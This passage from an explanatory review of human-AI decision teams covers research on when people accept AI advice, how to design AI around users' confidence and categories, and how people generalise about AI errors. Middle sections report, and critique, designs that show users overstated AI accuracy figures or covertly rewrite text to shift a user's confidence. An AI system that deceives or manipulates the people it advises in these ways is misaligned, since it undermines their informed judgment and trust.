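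The paper works out the general relationship for two classes, assuming that her errors and the AI's are independent. If a is her accuracy when she feels sure and e is the AI's error rate on the same cases:

D = a × e + (1 − a) × (1 − e)

With a = 0.9, lowering the AI's error rate by ten points lowers disagreement by eight points, but with a = 0.5 it doesn't change disagreement, because a right answer is no more likely than a wrong one to match a guess.

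The paper also proves that the conflict gets worse as a single model approaches the best possible imitator, as long as changes that help it imitate her also hurt its accuracy on the unsure cases. Near that point, almost no disagreement is left to remove, so each further reduction needs a relatively large change to the model, and the accuracy lost per unit of agreement gained grows without limit. The conflict depends on the two aims competing within one model, and a sufficiently flexible classifier could in principle imitate her on one kind of photograph and correct her on the other.

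### Two models and a switch

The proposed remedy is to train two models. The imitator learns to reproduce her answers, with more weight on cases where she is confident, and the corrector learns the correct labels, with more weight on cases where she is unsure. For each new case, software chooses which model's answer to show her, and she still makes the final decision. In the nurse's example, combining the corrector's 85% accuracy with the imitator's 5% disagreement with her would make the team right on 83.8% of the unsure photographs and 86.9% overall, compared with 84% overall for the compromise.

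Ideally, the switch would depend on whether she feels sure, but the software can't detect that. Instead, it compares the two models' confidence in their own answers and shows her the more confident model's answer. Each model should be most confident on the kind of case it was trained for.

The paper proves that the team's accuracy with this switch is at most ε below what it would be if the software knew her confidence. The proof assumes that the imitating model is the more confident one on every case where she feels sure. It also assumes that when she feels unsure and this model is still the more confident one, it is at most ε less likely to be right than the other model. These assumptions rule out most of the ways the switch could fail, so designers would have to check them on their own data.

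A second result is a lower bound on how much two models improve on one. The bound is largest when sure and unsure cases are equally common, when the user is reliable on the cases she feels sure about, and when the two models differ greatly. If she feels unsure on only 2% of cases, a single model can be fitted to the other 98% and lose little. Simulations with invented college applicants showed the same pattern.

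The main test used the photographs of objects and dogs from Mahmood and colleagues. A simulated person working alone was right on 65.1% of them:

| AI | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Imitates the user | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Corrects the user | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained on the team's error rate | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Pair, switched by the user's confidence | 80.4% | 74.8% |
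| Pair, switched by the models' confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The single model in the fourth row, which the paper calls behaviour-aware, is meant to minimise the team loss by itself. The pair is 4.2 points better than this model and 6.0 points better than the ordinary AI. The paper reports these gains as relative increases of 6% and 9%. When the imitating model is used alone, the user is less accurate than she would be without any AI, because she comes to trust it and then gets poor advice on the dogs.

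This test used simulated users. A program made the team decisions by following the rule above, with thresholds drawn between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers used human data to estimate how often people mistake one class for another and how confident they are. The results therefore show only that an AI designed for this user model helps users who behave exactly as the model assumes.

The pair is also a much better classifier than the ordinary AI, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trust. The researchers again stopped training each model at roughly human accuracy, but two specialists with a good switch were 12.8 points more accurate than one generalist. Some of the team's gain must come from better answers, regardless of how much she trusts them. A fairer test would compare the pair with a single model that is also right 82.6% of the time.

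The last row also shows that this user loses accuracy by deciding for herself. She was right on 75.1% of the photographs, but would have been right on 82.6% if she had accepted every answer. In this experiment, the pair reduces the accuracy lost to her habits but still leaves a loss of 7.5 points. She would do better to hand over every decision, unless she adds something the accuracy figure leaves out, such as legal responsibility or the ability to notice new kinds of error.

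### Does agreement really make people accept more?

The 2024 experiment used real people and photographs from the same collection, so it allows a rough check of the disagreement rule. The check assumes that people feel sure about the objects and unsure about the dogs. The ordinary AI was right on 86% of the objects and the weighted one on 63%. If the AIs' errors were independent of people's errors, the ordinary AI would have disagreed with people on about a quarter of the objects and the weighted one on more than 40%. The rule then predicts that people would accept about 75% of the ordinary AI's answers on the dogs and fewer than 60% of the weighted AI's.

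The results suggest the opposite. With the ordinary AI, people closed 60% of the gap between their own accuracy on the dogs (46%) and the AI's (61%). With the weighted AI, they closed 72% of the gap. Switching to the weighted AI raised team accuracy by seven points in the experiment, whereas switching from the ordinary AI to the correcting one raised it by less than one point in the simulations.

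The best evidence so far on these photographs suggests that the rule exaggerates how much people hold disagreement against an AI, at least at first. It doesn't cleanly refute the rule, because the figures for people alone come from other photographs, and the correcting AI in the simulations was slightly less accurate than the one people used. Eighteen photographs may also be too few for anyone to lose trust in an AI.

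Even if the rule is right, one might object that the remedy earns trust by agreeing with the user on cases where she may be wrong. A doctor who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis would get a second opinion designed to match it. Within the model, this does no harm, because she keeps her own answer on those cases whatever the AI recommends, and the agreement makes her more willing to accept good advice on other cases.

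The reply holds only if the nurse never changes her mind when she feels sure. In the share-price study, people with above-median confidence switched to the AI's answer in 23% of the cases where it contradicted them. If the nurse is wrong on 10% of the photographs she feels sure about, and would correct 23% of those errors when a reliable classifier disagreed, an imitator lowers her accuracy on those photographs by 2.3 percentage points. The net loss would be smaller because a reliable classifier would occasionally mislead her, but it would fall on the cases where she is least likely to look for help.

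She also mistakenly takes agreement as a sign that the AI is reliable. The agreement comes from a model trained to repeat her answers, while a second model produces the advice she gets when she is unsure, so agreement isn't evidence that the advice is good. If a new camera makes the second model worse, the first model's answers will still match hers, and she will keep accepting bad advice.

### Estimating acceptance from past behaviour

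The weight 1 − F(C) is the probability that the user will accept the AI's answer. A designer can estimate this probability from the user's past decisions instead of deriving it from a theory about thresholds or disagreement. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) proposes this for experts who must make every final decision themselves.

The designer first collects the expert's answers to the training cases and her confidence in each. He then shows her advice that contradicts some of those answers and records whether she accepts it. A standard learning program uses these data to estimate A, the probability that she will accept contradicting advice, given the features of the case and her confidence. Unlike the threshold rule, this estimate can capture habits unrelated to confidence, such as a nurse refusing every correction on children's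 skin.

Their algorithm, TeamRules, uses A to choose a short list of if-then rules. An example might be "if the mole is new and larger than 6 mm, advise suspicious". If no rule covers a case, the expert gets no advice. Let ŷ be the advice if there is any and her own answer h otherwise, and let y be the correct answer. The loss on each training case is:

A × 1(ŷ ≠ y) + k × 1(ŷ ≠ h)

The first term gives more weight to cases where the nurse would listen. The second adds a penalty of k each time the advice contradicts her, because she needs time to compare it with her own view. A wrong decision counts as 1, so with k = 1 the algorithm should give no advice, since the benefit of correcting her would only equal the penalty even when she was certain to be wrong. A wrong decision lowers the nurse's utility by 4, so if reconsidering an answer lowers it by 0.1, k is 0.1/4, or 0.025. Once the rules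 are in place, the software also withholds any advice that she is more likely to refuse than accept.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested this on simulated users who accepted advice in different ways. The table gives the share of wrong final decisions on credit-risk data when contradictions cost nothing. The "ordinary rules" always give advice and ignore the user. The "rules using past answers" take account of where she errs but not of what she accepts:

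| Simulated user | Alone | TeamRules | Rules using past answers | Ordinary rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only where she is weak | 22.9% | 11.1% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| Accepts mostly where she is weak | 22.9% | 21.1% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Accepts only where she is strong | 22.0% | 22.0% | 25.2% | 41.2% |

The user in the top row already knows when to accept advice, so the ordinary rules work slightly better than TeamRules. The user in the bottom row accepts advice only on cases where she is always right, so advice can't help her. The ordinary rules nearly double her errors, while TeamRules learns not to advise her. For the user in the middle row, who is probably the most realistic, TeamRules lowers the error rate by less than two percentage points. On other datasets, the reduction was sometimes only a tenth of a point.

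Most of the benefit therefore comes from holding back advice that would do harm. These results assume that the algorithm knows exactly when the user will accept its advice. When the researchers estimated this from limited data and applied a penalty of 0.3 for each contradiction, TeamRules generally beat the rules based on past answers until the estimate's accuracy dropped to between 60% and 85%, depending on the simulated user. They did not test TeamRules on real experts, who would have to answer many cases before the designer had enough data about them.

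The estimate also treats the nurse's acceptance as a fixed fact about her and the case. If she notices that the software gives advice only when there is good reason to, she may start accepting more of it, and the old estimate will be too low.

### Using the estimate to change what people accept

TeamRules takes the user's habits as given and adapts the advice to them. Vodrahalli and colleagues instead used their model of people's habits to get people to take more of the advice, by showing them the overstated confidence figures described in the previous section.

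They counted a rise in people's confidence in the final answer as an improvement, along with the gain in accuracy. Counting confidence is hard to justify in terms of team utility. If the nurse makes the same decision but feels surer about it, no patient is better off, and she may be less willing to reconsider when new evidence arrives.

In the share-price study, experimenters assigned the AI's stated accuracy at random, so any difference in acceptance came from the figure itself. Raising the figure from 51% to 80% clearly increased acceptance among people who were sure of themselves, but the effect on unsure people was small and not statistically significant. Exaggerating an AI's accuracy may therefore mostly weaken resistance among people who believe they have good reason to disagree. This helps if they are overconfident, but if they have information the AI lacks, it leads them to discard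 that information.

### Different kinds of user

A single model fitted to all users may not describe any of them accurately. Suppose half of the nurses accept 80% of advice when unsure and 20% when sure, while the other half do the opposite. On average, nurses accept 50% of the advice in both situations. A designer who looks only at the average will weight all cases equally and train an ordinary classifier, which suits neither group.

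*Mix and Match* (Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues, 2024) instead describes the population as a mixture of several types, each with its own way of using advice. Its method infers the types and how each one decides from a limited number of decisions that people made with AI help. On real behavioural data, the method predicted people's decisions better than the methods it was compared with.

In the nurse example, a few decisions can be enough to identify a nurse's group. A nurse in the first group is four times as likely as one in the second to accept advice when she is unsure. After three such acceptances, assuming each is independent of the others, the odds are 64 to 1 that she belongs to the first group. The clinic could then give her a classifier trained for the cases on which her group accepts advice. Real groups will overlap more than these, so identifying a user's group will take more decisions.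 Better predictions of users' decisions also don't guarantee better teams, because someone still has to use the predictions to design an AI and test it with people.

AI assistance can also change how people reach their own answers, which is a problem for models that treat those answers as fixed. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) estimates how different forms of assistance change how much weight people give each piece of information. Its model predicted people's behaviour better than several alternatives, and the paper found that the effects of assistance vary with people's thinking styles.

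### Changing the user's confidence

If users rely on their own confidence, a designer could try to change that confidence instead of the AI. Takayanagi and colleagues call this self-confidence shaping. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, confident people accepted its advice 27.9% of the time and unsure people 41.2%. When it disagreed and was wrong, the figures were 20.9% and 43.2%. They estimate that perfect control over people's confidence could improve team performance by 47.6% in cases of under-reliance and 51.6% in cases of over-reliance.

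These percentages are relative differences between acceptance rates, not gains in accuracy. The rise from 27.9% to 41.2% is 13.3 points, and it applies only when the AI contradicts a confident person and is right. If the designer lowers that person's confidence without knowing whether the AI is right, she will also accept more wrong advice. If the AI contradicted her 100 times and was right half the time, she would correct about 7 more of her own errors and make about 11 new ones. Lowering her confidence helps only if the AI is right in more than about 63% of the contradictions. A designer who could tell which advice was wrong could hide that advice instead of lowering her confidence.

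The calculation also assumes that making a confident person unsure would make her behave like people who were already unsure. The study didn't test this. People may have felt unsure about different companies, or they may have been more cautious in general, and either could affect how they used advice.

Simple programs that used information about the participant and the text predicted whether a participant's confidence was high or low with 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also tested whether tone influenced confidence. They wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each company summary without changing the facts, and randomly chose which one each participant read. People were more confident after reading the positive and negative versions than the neutral one, but the correlation between the strength of the tone and confidence was only 0.22, so tone accounts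 for about 5% of the variation in confidence.

The paper proposes a system that notices when a financial expert is likely to lack confidence and rewrites the summary in a more emotional tone, so that she relies on her own judgment instead of a weaker AI's. The paper doesn't discuss whether this would be manipulation, but there are good reasons to think it would. The expert wouldn't know that the software had chosen the wording to affect her confidence. The summary is also the evidence she has to judge, and a cheerful version may well make her expect the price to rise as well as feel more confident.

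A defender could answer that every text has some tone and that nobody has shown a neutral tone leads to the best decisions. If a different wording helps experts avoid bad advice, refusing to use it leaves them more likely to follow that advice. This argument is stronger if the expert knows about the system and has agreed to it, though the wording might then have less effect. It is weaker if the AI's seller sets the target, because the seller could profit from making experts doubt themselves and use its product more.

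The clinic can change the nurse's confidence more honestly by showing her how often she has been right. If she feels 95% sure about hairy-skin photographs but has been right on only 14 of the last 20, learning this gives her a reason to be less confident and to consider the classifier's answer. She can check the figure and object if those 20 cases were unusually hard.

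## Users who can only sort cases into categories

When the nurse hands cases over unseen, she must treat all cases that look alike to her the same way, so she will sometimes hand over one she would have handled better than the AI. Greenwood and colleagues ask what AI a designer should build for such a user.

### The category model

Their model describes each case by a list of yes-or-no features. The user sees some of these features and the AI receives some, with possible overlap. A human category is a set of cases that match on every feature the user sees, and a machine category is a set that match on every feature the AI receives. The right action in each case is a number. Whoever acts chooses a number, and the loss is the square of its distance from the right one, so one error of ten units adds as much loss as a hundred errors of one unit.

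The user hands a case to the AI if the AI's expected loss in that case's category is lower than her own. If she keeps the case, her best choice is the average of the right actions in that category. Her expected loss is then the variance of those actions, which is their average squared distance from that average.

To fit this to the nurse, suppose she now works by telephone and sets how many days each patient can wait for a dermatologist. She hears the patient's history but cannot see the photograph, while the software receives the photograph but not the history. Greenwood and colleagues give an example with four categories on each side, and we can read its numbers as days. All sixteen combinations are equally common:

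| | Photo type 1 | Photo type 2 | Photo type 3 | Photo type 4 | Nurse's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 12 |
| History 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 12 |
| History 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| History 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 12 |
| Ordinary software's answer | 14 | 12 | 40 | 10 | |
| Specialised software's answer | 5.33 | 2.67 | 40 | 0 | |

The ordinary software gives the average of each column, which is the best it can do if it has to handle every patient. However, the nurse always gets history 3 right, so she will never hand those patients over. The specialised software therefore leaves history 3 out of its averages. The expected losses are:

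| | Nurse | Ordinary software | Specialised software |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| History 2 | 272 | 78 | 14.2 |
| History 3 | 0 | 590 | 1,048.9 |
| History 4 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| Average when deciding every case | 204 | 202 | 267.6 |
| Team loss with the nurse | | 54.5 | 5.3 |

With either program, the nurse hands over patients with histories 1, 2 and 4 and keeps those with history 3. Specialising the software cuts the team loss by about nine tenths, although it makes the software much worse on its own. The software still gets no information about an individual patient's history, but its designer knows that no patient handed to it has history 3.

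### Choosing what the AI should handle

The best AI depends on which cases the nurse hands over, and which cases she hands over depends on the AI. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the designer can avoid this circularity by choosing which of the nurse's categories the AI should handle, fitting the AI to those alone, and leaving the rest to her. If the designer chooses the best set, she will hand over exactly those categories (if her loss equals the AI's in some category, it doesn't matter who takes it).

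The total he has to minimise has two parts:

team loss = Σ P(C) × V(C) + Σ P(K*) × V(K*)

The first sum covers the human categories C that the nurse keeps. P(C) is the share of cases in C, and V(C) is the variance of the right actions in C. The second sum covers the machine categories. K* is the part of a machine category that falls within the human categories assigned to the AI.

In the example, the nurse's part is zero because the right answer doesn't vary within history 3. For photo type 1, the software's remaining cases have right answers of 8, 0 and 8, with a variance of 14.2. These are three sixteenths of all cases, so they add 2.67. Photo type 2 adds another 2.67 and the other two types add nothing, so the total is 5.33. A good division therefore leaves the nurse with categories in which one answer suits everyone, and gives the software categories that have similar right answers for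 the same photo type.

The designer's gain from this can be arbitrarily large. For example, with two histories and two photo types, the right answers might be 10 and 11 days for the first history and 0 and 21 days for the second. Ordinary software answers 5 and 16, for a loss of 25 in each history. The nurse keeps the first history at a loss of 0.25 and hands over the second, so the team loss is about 12.6. Software that answers 0 and 21 is perfect on the second history and reduces the team loss to 0.125. As the right answers for the second history move further apart, the team loss with ordinary software grows without limit, while software specialised to that history keeps it at 0.125.

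A seller who is paid for every hand-over might prefer a third design, which answers 10 and 11. It is perfect on the first history and has a loss of 100 on the second, where the nurse's own loss is 110.25. She hands over everything, and the team loss is 50. Even the best design that she would use for both histories has a team loss of about 45, which is worse than letting the ordinary software decide every case alone. Greenwood and colleagues prove that this can happen in an unlimited range of settings. High usage is therefore poor evidence that a tool is well designed, even when every user chooses rationally.

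### Why the search is hard

With four human categories, the designer can try all 16 possible sets. But if the nurse sees six yes-or-no features, she has 64 categories, and there are about 18 quintillion possible sets. The designer also can't judge the categories one at a time, because adding one to the AI's set changes the AI's best answers for the others. History 3 was a bad category to give the AI mainly because it raised the answers for the other three.

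Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no algorithm can always do it quickly (in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of distinct cases) unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They start from a problem already known to be hard, finding the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to each other, and turn each point into a human category and each link into a machine category. An algorithm that could always design the best AI quickly could therefore also solve the network problem quickly.

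The designer can still find the best AI quickly in some cases. One is when the right answer is a sum of two parts, the first depending only on what the user sees and the second only on what the AI receives, and the two sets of features are statistically independent. Suppose the patient's history adds 0, 2, 4 or 30 days and the photograph adds 0 or 10. The nurse's loss is 25 in every category because the photograph is all she is missing. The software's loss depends only on how much the histories assigned to it differ from each other, so for any given number of histories, the designer should choose ones that are next to each other when sorted by days:

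| Histories given to the software | Team loss |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| 0 | 18.75 |
| 0 and 2 | 13 |
| 0, 2 and 4 | 8.25 |
| All four | 149 |

For 64 categories, he would have to compare only about two thousand runs of neighbouring categories. The search is also manageable when either party has only a few features that the other lacks. For instance, if the nurse's only private information is two yes-or-no answers, she has four categories for each combination of shared features. Checking whether any design would reduce the team's loss to zero is also quick.

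All of this assumes that the designer knows the right action in every case and how common each case is. Greenwood and colleagues assume this to find out how hard the problem is at best, since knowing less cannot make the designer's task easier.

### Retraining on the cases people hand over

A company might release ordinary software, see which cases people hand over, retrain it on those cases, and repeat. This requires much less knowledge, and it can happen without a plan if the company regularly retrains on recent use. Each round that makes a meaningful change lowers the team loss, because the software improves on the cases it receives and users then reconsider which ones to hand over. The process must eventually stop because the number of possible sets of categories is finite.

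However, retraining may stop too early. Suppose the right answers are 0 and 10 days for one history and 0 and 22 for the other. Ordinary software answers 0 and 16 for both histories, with a loss of 18 on each. The nurse's own losses are 25 and 121, so she hands over both. Retraining on everything she hands over produces the same software, and the team loss stays at 18. If the designer had specialised the software in the second history, it would have made no errors on that history, the nurse would have taken back the first, and the team loss would have been 12.5. The designer never finds this out from usage data, because his current software is good enough for the nurse to use it on both histories.

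This is a local optimum, a design that neither retraining nor a change in the user's choices will improve, although a better one exists. It can be very different from the best design. In an example from Greenwood and colleagues with four human categories and two machine categories, people use the first version of the AI in only one category. After retraining, they use it in a second category too, and the process ends with an AI that answers 0.3 and 0.85. The best AI answers 0.9 and 0.1, and people would use it in a category that the retrained one never handles.

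They also simulated the process on random problems in which the right answer was a weighted sum of the features and every case was equally common. The table gives the share of 1,000 problems in which retraining found the best AI. The user and the AI had no features in common:

| | AI receives 1 feature | AI receives 3 features | AI receives 6 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| User sees 1 feature | 39% | 69% | 86% |
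| User sees 3 features | 31% | 49% | 62% |
| User sees 6 features | 26% | 39% | 52% |

Retraining succeeded less often when the user saw more features, because she had more categories and the designer had more sets to choose from. In separate simulations where both sides had the same number of features, the team's loss after retraining came close to the lowest possible as that number grew. So retraining often finds a good AI even when it misses the best one.

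These simulations use problems whose right answer is the sum of two independent parts, a kind the designer can solve quickly anyway. They show that retraining can make up for the designer's ignorance of the user and the cases, but not how it performs on problems where the search is hard. Greenwood and colleagues propose testing retraining on less regular problems.

### Users who want to keep control

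In the model, the user hands over a case whenever the AI's expected loss is lower than hers, but many people distrust software or prefer to decide for themselves. Greenwood and colleagues sketch two ways to include this. The designer could assume that she hands over a category only if the AI is better than her by some factor, or he could add a penalty when the AI's answers differ greatly from hers. The researchers warn that their results may not hold for such users.

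Suppose the telephone nurse hands over a case only where the software's loss is less than a quarter of her own. That threshold is 68 for histories 1, 2 and 4. The ordinary software's losses there are 70, 78 and 70, so she never uses it, and the team loss is 204. She would still hand over all three histories to the specialised software, for a team loss of 5.3. Her reluctance makes specialising more valuable in this example, but it also prevents the designer from arriving at the specialised software by retraining, because she never hands over any cases for him to learn from.

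The main results also hold if a user's categories come from habit rather than missing information. For example, the nurse might hear the patient's age but never take it into account. The designer still has to know which categories the nurse uses, and the model takes them as given.

### Error patterns that people can learn

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn an AI's error boundary, the division between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, played a game in which objects came down an assembly line and a simulated AI named Marvin recommended whether to call each one defective. They could accept the recommendation, which earned 4 cents if right and lost 16 cents if wrong, or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting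 therefore made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time.

The workers could see Marvin's recommendation before choosing, so they weren't strictly handing over cases without knowing the AI's answer. But the experimenters had picked the defective objects at random, so workers couldn't tell from a recommendation itself whether it was right. They had to learn from feedback which shapes, sizes and colours Marvin got wrong.

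Each version of the game had 25 workers, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. This may also have removed people who tried and failed to learn the pattern, so the results probably make learning look easier than it was.

Marvin failed on all small circles, but one worker took about 45 rounds to treat them all alike. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to refuse small red circles but kept accepting small blue ones. She learned about the blue ones after further losses, then made a mistake on another red one. In the terms of Greenwood and colleagues, she had started with a category that was too narrow. Other workers could make the opposite mistake and distrust everything small.

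Workers earned more when Marvin's errors followed one rule, such as "red and square", than when they followed two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". They also generally earned less when the objects had more features. But with the number of features held constant, scores rose as a single rule gained more conditions. Bansal and colleagues attributed this to the errors becoming more specific.

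They also varied how consistently Marvin followed the rule:

| Error rate on objects that fit the rule | Error rate on other objects | What workers learned |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 85% or 70% | 0% | The share choosing the better option rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 15% | The share stayed close to 50% |

People learned more slowly when Marvin was occasionally right on the bad objects, and they hardly learned at all when it was occasionally wrong on the good ones. The payoffs may explain part of this difference. When Marvin is always right on the good objects, accepting earns 4 cents each time. When it is right on 85% of them, accepting earns an average of 1 cent, and one loss cancels four gains. The workers in the last row therefore had much less to gain from finding the rule, and they were also less likely to find it.

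An AI's errors can look random to a user who can't see the feature that explains them. This is usual in the category model, where the telephone nurse can't tell which patients with history 2 have a type 2 photograph. The results suggest that if the AI makes scattered errors in a category, she may not learn that the category is worth handing to the AI.

Bansal and colleagues recommend choosing models whose errors are simple and consistent, even if they are slightly less accurate. They also advise against updates that add errors where users have learned to trust the AI, citing their earlier finding that a more accurate update can make the team perform worse. Greenwood and colleagues assume that after each round of retraining the user knows where the new version does better than she does, but a user who took 45 rounds to learn about small circles would need time to notice that the pattern had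 changed.

### Guessing from one answer to another

Marvin did one job, and every object had a few visible features. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions on almost anything, so nobody can see how they do on every kind of question. Users have to guess from the few answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes these guesses with a "human generalisation function", which gives a person's belief that a model will get one question right, given how the person saw it do on another. The category model is a special case in which the person holds the same belief about all cases that look alike to them.

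A better model can be less useful if users guess wrongly about what it can do. In an example from the paper, one model can only do arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The user correctly limits the first model to arithmetic but assumes that the second can do all mathematics. The first model then correctly answers every question she gives it. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the second gets a third of them wrong. She still gets more right answers in total from the second model, so it is the worse choice only if its wrong answers do enough harm to outweigh the extra right ones.

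To measure how people guess, the researchers asked online participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, from law and literature to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change it.

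BERT, a small and fairly old language model, learned to predict the changes from the text. Given one pair of questions that changed people's minds and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. A rule that used only whether the first answer was right was correct 60% of the time. BERT predicted that people revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). For example, people who see a model fail a basic question about colours come to doubt it on chemistry, but their beliefs change little if it passes.

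Vafa and colleagues then compared these beliefs, as estimated by BERT, with the actual answers of eight models: Alpaca 7B, Llama-2 in three sizes, StripedHyena Nous 7B, Mistral Instruct 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If b is the person's belief that the model will be right, the score for a question is b when the model is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong. A larger α puts more weight on doubting the wrong answers, and corresponds to a user who hands over a question only if b is at least α/(1 + α). They divided the total by the highest score the model could have reached:

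| Model | User who requires 50% confidence | User who requires 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 has the best score in the first column and the worst in the second. The researchers conclude that large models can give people false confidence, so a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it when mistakes have serious consequences.

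The second column doesn't quite support this. At 99%, α is 99, and after the division the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt wrong answers, not on how many wrong answers there are. Suppose GPT-4 is wrong on 20% of questions and Alpaca on 60%. People would believe GPT-4's wrong answers slightly more, at about 62% against 61%, but they would see three times as many from Alpaca. The gap between the two scores is also small and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The study gives good evidence that people generalise in predictable ways, but weaker evidence that better models leave cautious users worse off.

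### Judging AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that some answers change people's beliefs about an AI because people judge it as they would judge a student. On this account, people assume that the AI has a general level of ability and that questions that are hard for people are hard for it too.

For students, this works well. Suppose a strong student gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak student gets 75% and 15%. An easy question answered wrongly is five times as likely to come from the weak student, but a hard question answered wrongly is only about twice as likely. A right answer to a hard question is four times as likely to come from the strong student, while a right answer to an easy one says little about either. Easy failures and hard successes are therefore the most informative. Dreyfuss and Raux call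 it human projection when people apply this reasoning to an AI. They write the difficulty that a person expects the AI to have as:

expected difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

If λ is 0, she knows what the AI finds hard, and if λ is 1, she goes entirely by what people find hard.

They tested this on 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for adults recruited online. Its errors were almost unrelated to how hard people found a question, and it failed about a fifth of the easiest ones. Another 911 people predicted how well it would do, and expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest. A separate group of 222 made predictions for a random person instead, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty.

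People also revised their estimates as the theory predicts. A success on a hard question raised their opinion of ChatGPT more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy question lowered it more than a failure on a hard one. The difference was clearer for successes than for failures.

A field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, found a similar effect outside mathematics. About 900 current or expecting parents saw real exchanges in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. One group saw mistakes a person might make, like answering a question about which car seat to buy by explaining where to install one. The other group saw stranger mistakes, like answering that question with advice about baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless. At the end, 49% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting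 articles, compared with 39% of the second.

A more recent experiment did not find that errors on easy tasks put people off more than errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The experimenters controlled the results, so the study tested people's reactions, not a particular language model. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. They bid before seeing the tool's output, so this was an unseen hand-over.

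Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They were 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams and 25 when they were on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But in a separate questionnaire, errors on simple diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI more than errors on complex ones did.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters both whether a tool fails where people expect it to and how clearly they can see where it fails. In their experiment, the diagrams came in order of difficulty, so either pattern of failure was easy to spot. People may be willing to use a tool with strange weaknesses as long as they know what the weaknesses are. But the average bid can't show whether participants knew, because someone who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving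 her average unchanged.

People's bids also reacted only weakly to the error rate. If new diagrams succeed as often as the ones people saw, a chance to use the tool is worth 45 cents with one error in ten and 25 cents with five errors in ten. Bids fell by only 6 cents, compared with this 20-cent drop in value. This may be partly because people had to write the descriptions themselves, which took effort and might not have worked.

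### What the user has to know

A user who knows only the AI's overall average cannot make the category-by-category comparison that the model relies on. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) studies users in this position, when the AI is reliable on some cases but unreliable on similar ones and users cannot easily tell which are which.

If the telephone nurse knows only the overall averages, she compares her own loss of 204 with the ordinary software's 202 and hands over every patient. The team loss is then 202, whereas it would be 54.5 if she knew the categories. The specialised software is the best design for a user who knows her categories, but its average loss is 267.6, so a nurse who knows only the averages never uses it and the team loss is 204.

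Partial knowledge is enough in this example. Suppose she handles histories 1, 2 and 4 correctly but sometimes hands over patients with history 3 by mistake. Each mistake raises the team loss more with the specialised software, because its designer never prepared it for these patients. The specialised software still gives the lower team loss unless she hands over more than about 43% of the patients with history 3.

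Learning the losses from experience takes many cases. A user with 64 categories who wants twenty results from the AI in each must hand over 1,280 cases and find out the right answer to all of them. She also learns about the AI only in the categories where she uses it. If it happens to do badly on the first few cases in a category, she may stop handing over cases from that category and never discover her mistake.

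Dreyfuss and Raux ran an experiment that comes close to testing whether people learn what the model assumes they know. Their 117 participants passed 60 mathematics questions, one at a time, to either a human or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had got it right. Half of the questions were blue and half were green:

| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blue questions (easy for people) | 78% | 66% |
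| Green questions (hard for people) | 23% | 66% |

The best plan was to send blue questions to humans and green ones to the AI. The theory of human projection predicts that people will have trouble settling on this plan. Someone who sees the AI do well on green questions concludes that it has more ability and expects it to do well on blue ones too. People end up using the AI for every question or for none.

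When the experimenters gave the AI a name and made its answers appear as if someone were typing, 55% of participants chose the best plan at the end and 34% chose the AI for everything. When they described it as a "black box", 73% chose the best plan and 15% chose the AI for everything. So the way a designer presents an AI can affect how well people learn where to use it, even if its answers stay the same.

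Projection does not explain all of the remaining mistakes. A participant who sent 15 blue questions to the AI and 15 to the humans would see the AI do at least as well as the humans about three times in ten, just by chance. Mistakes on blue questions also had little effect on the number of right answers. Over ten questions of each colour, the best plan gets 14.4 right on average, and using the AI for everything gets 13.2.

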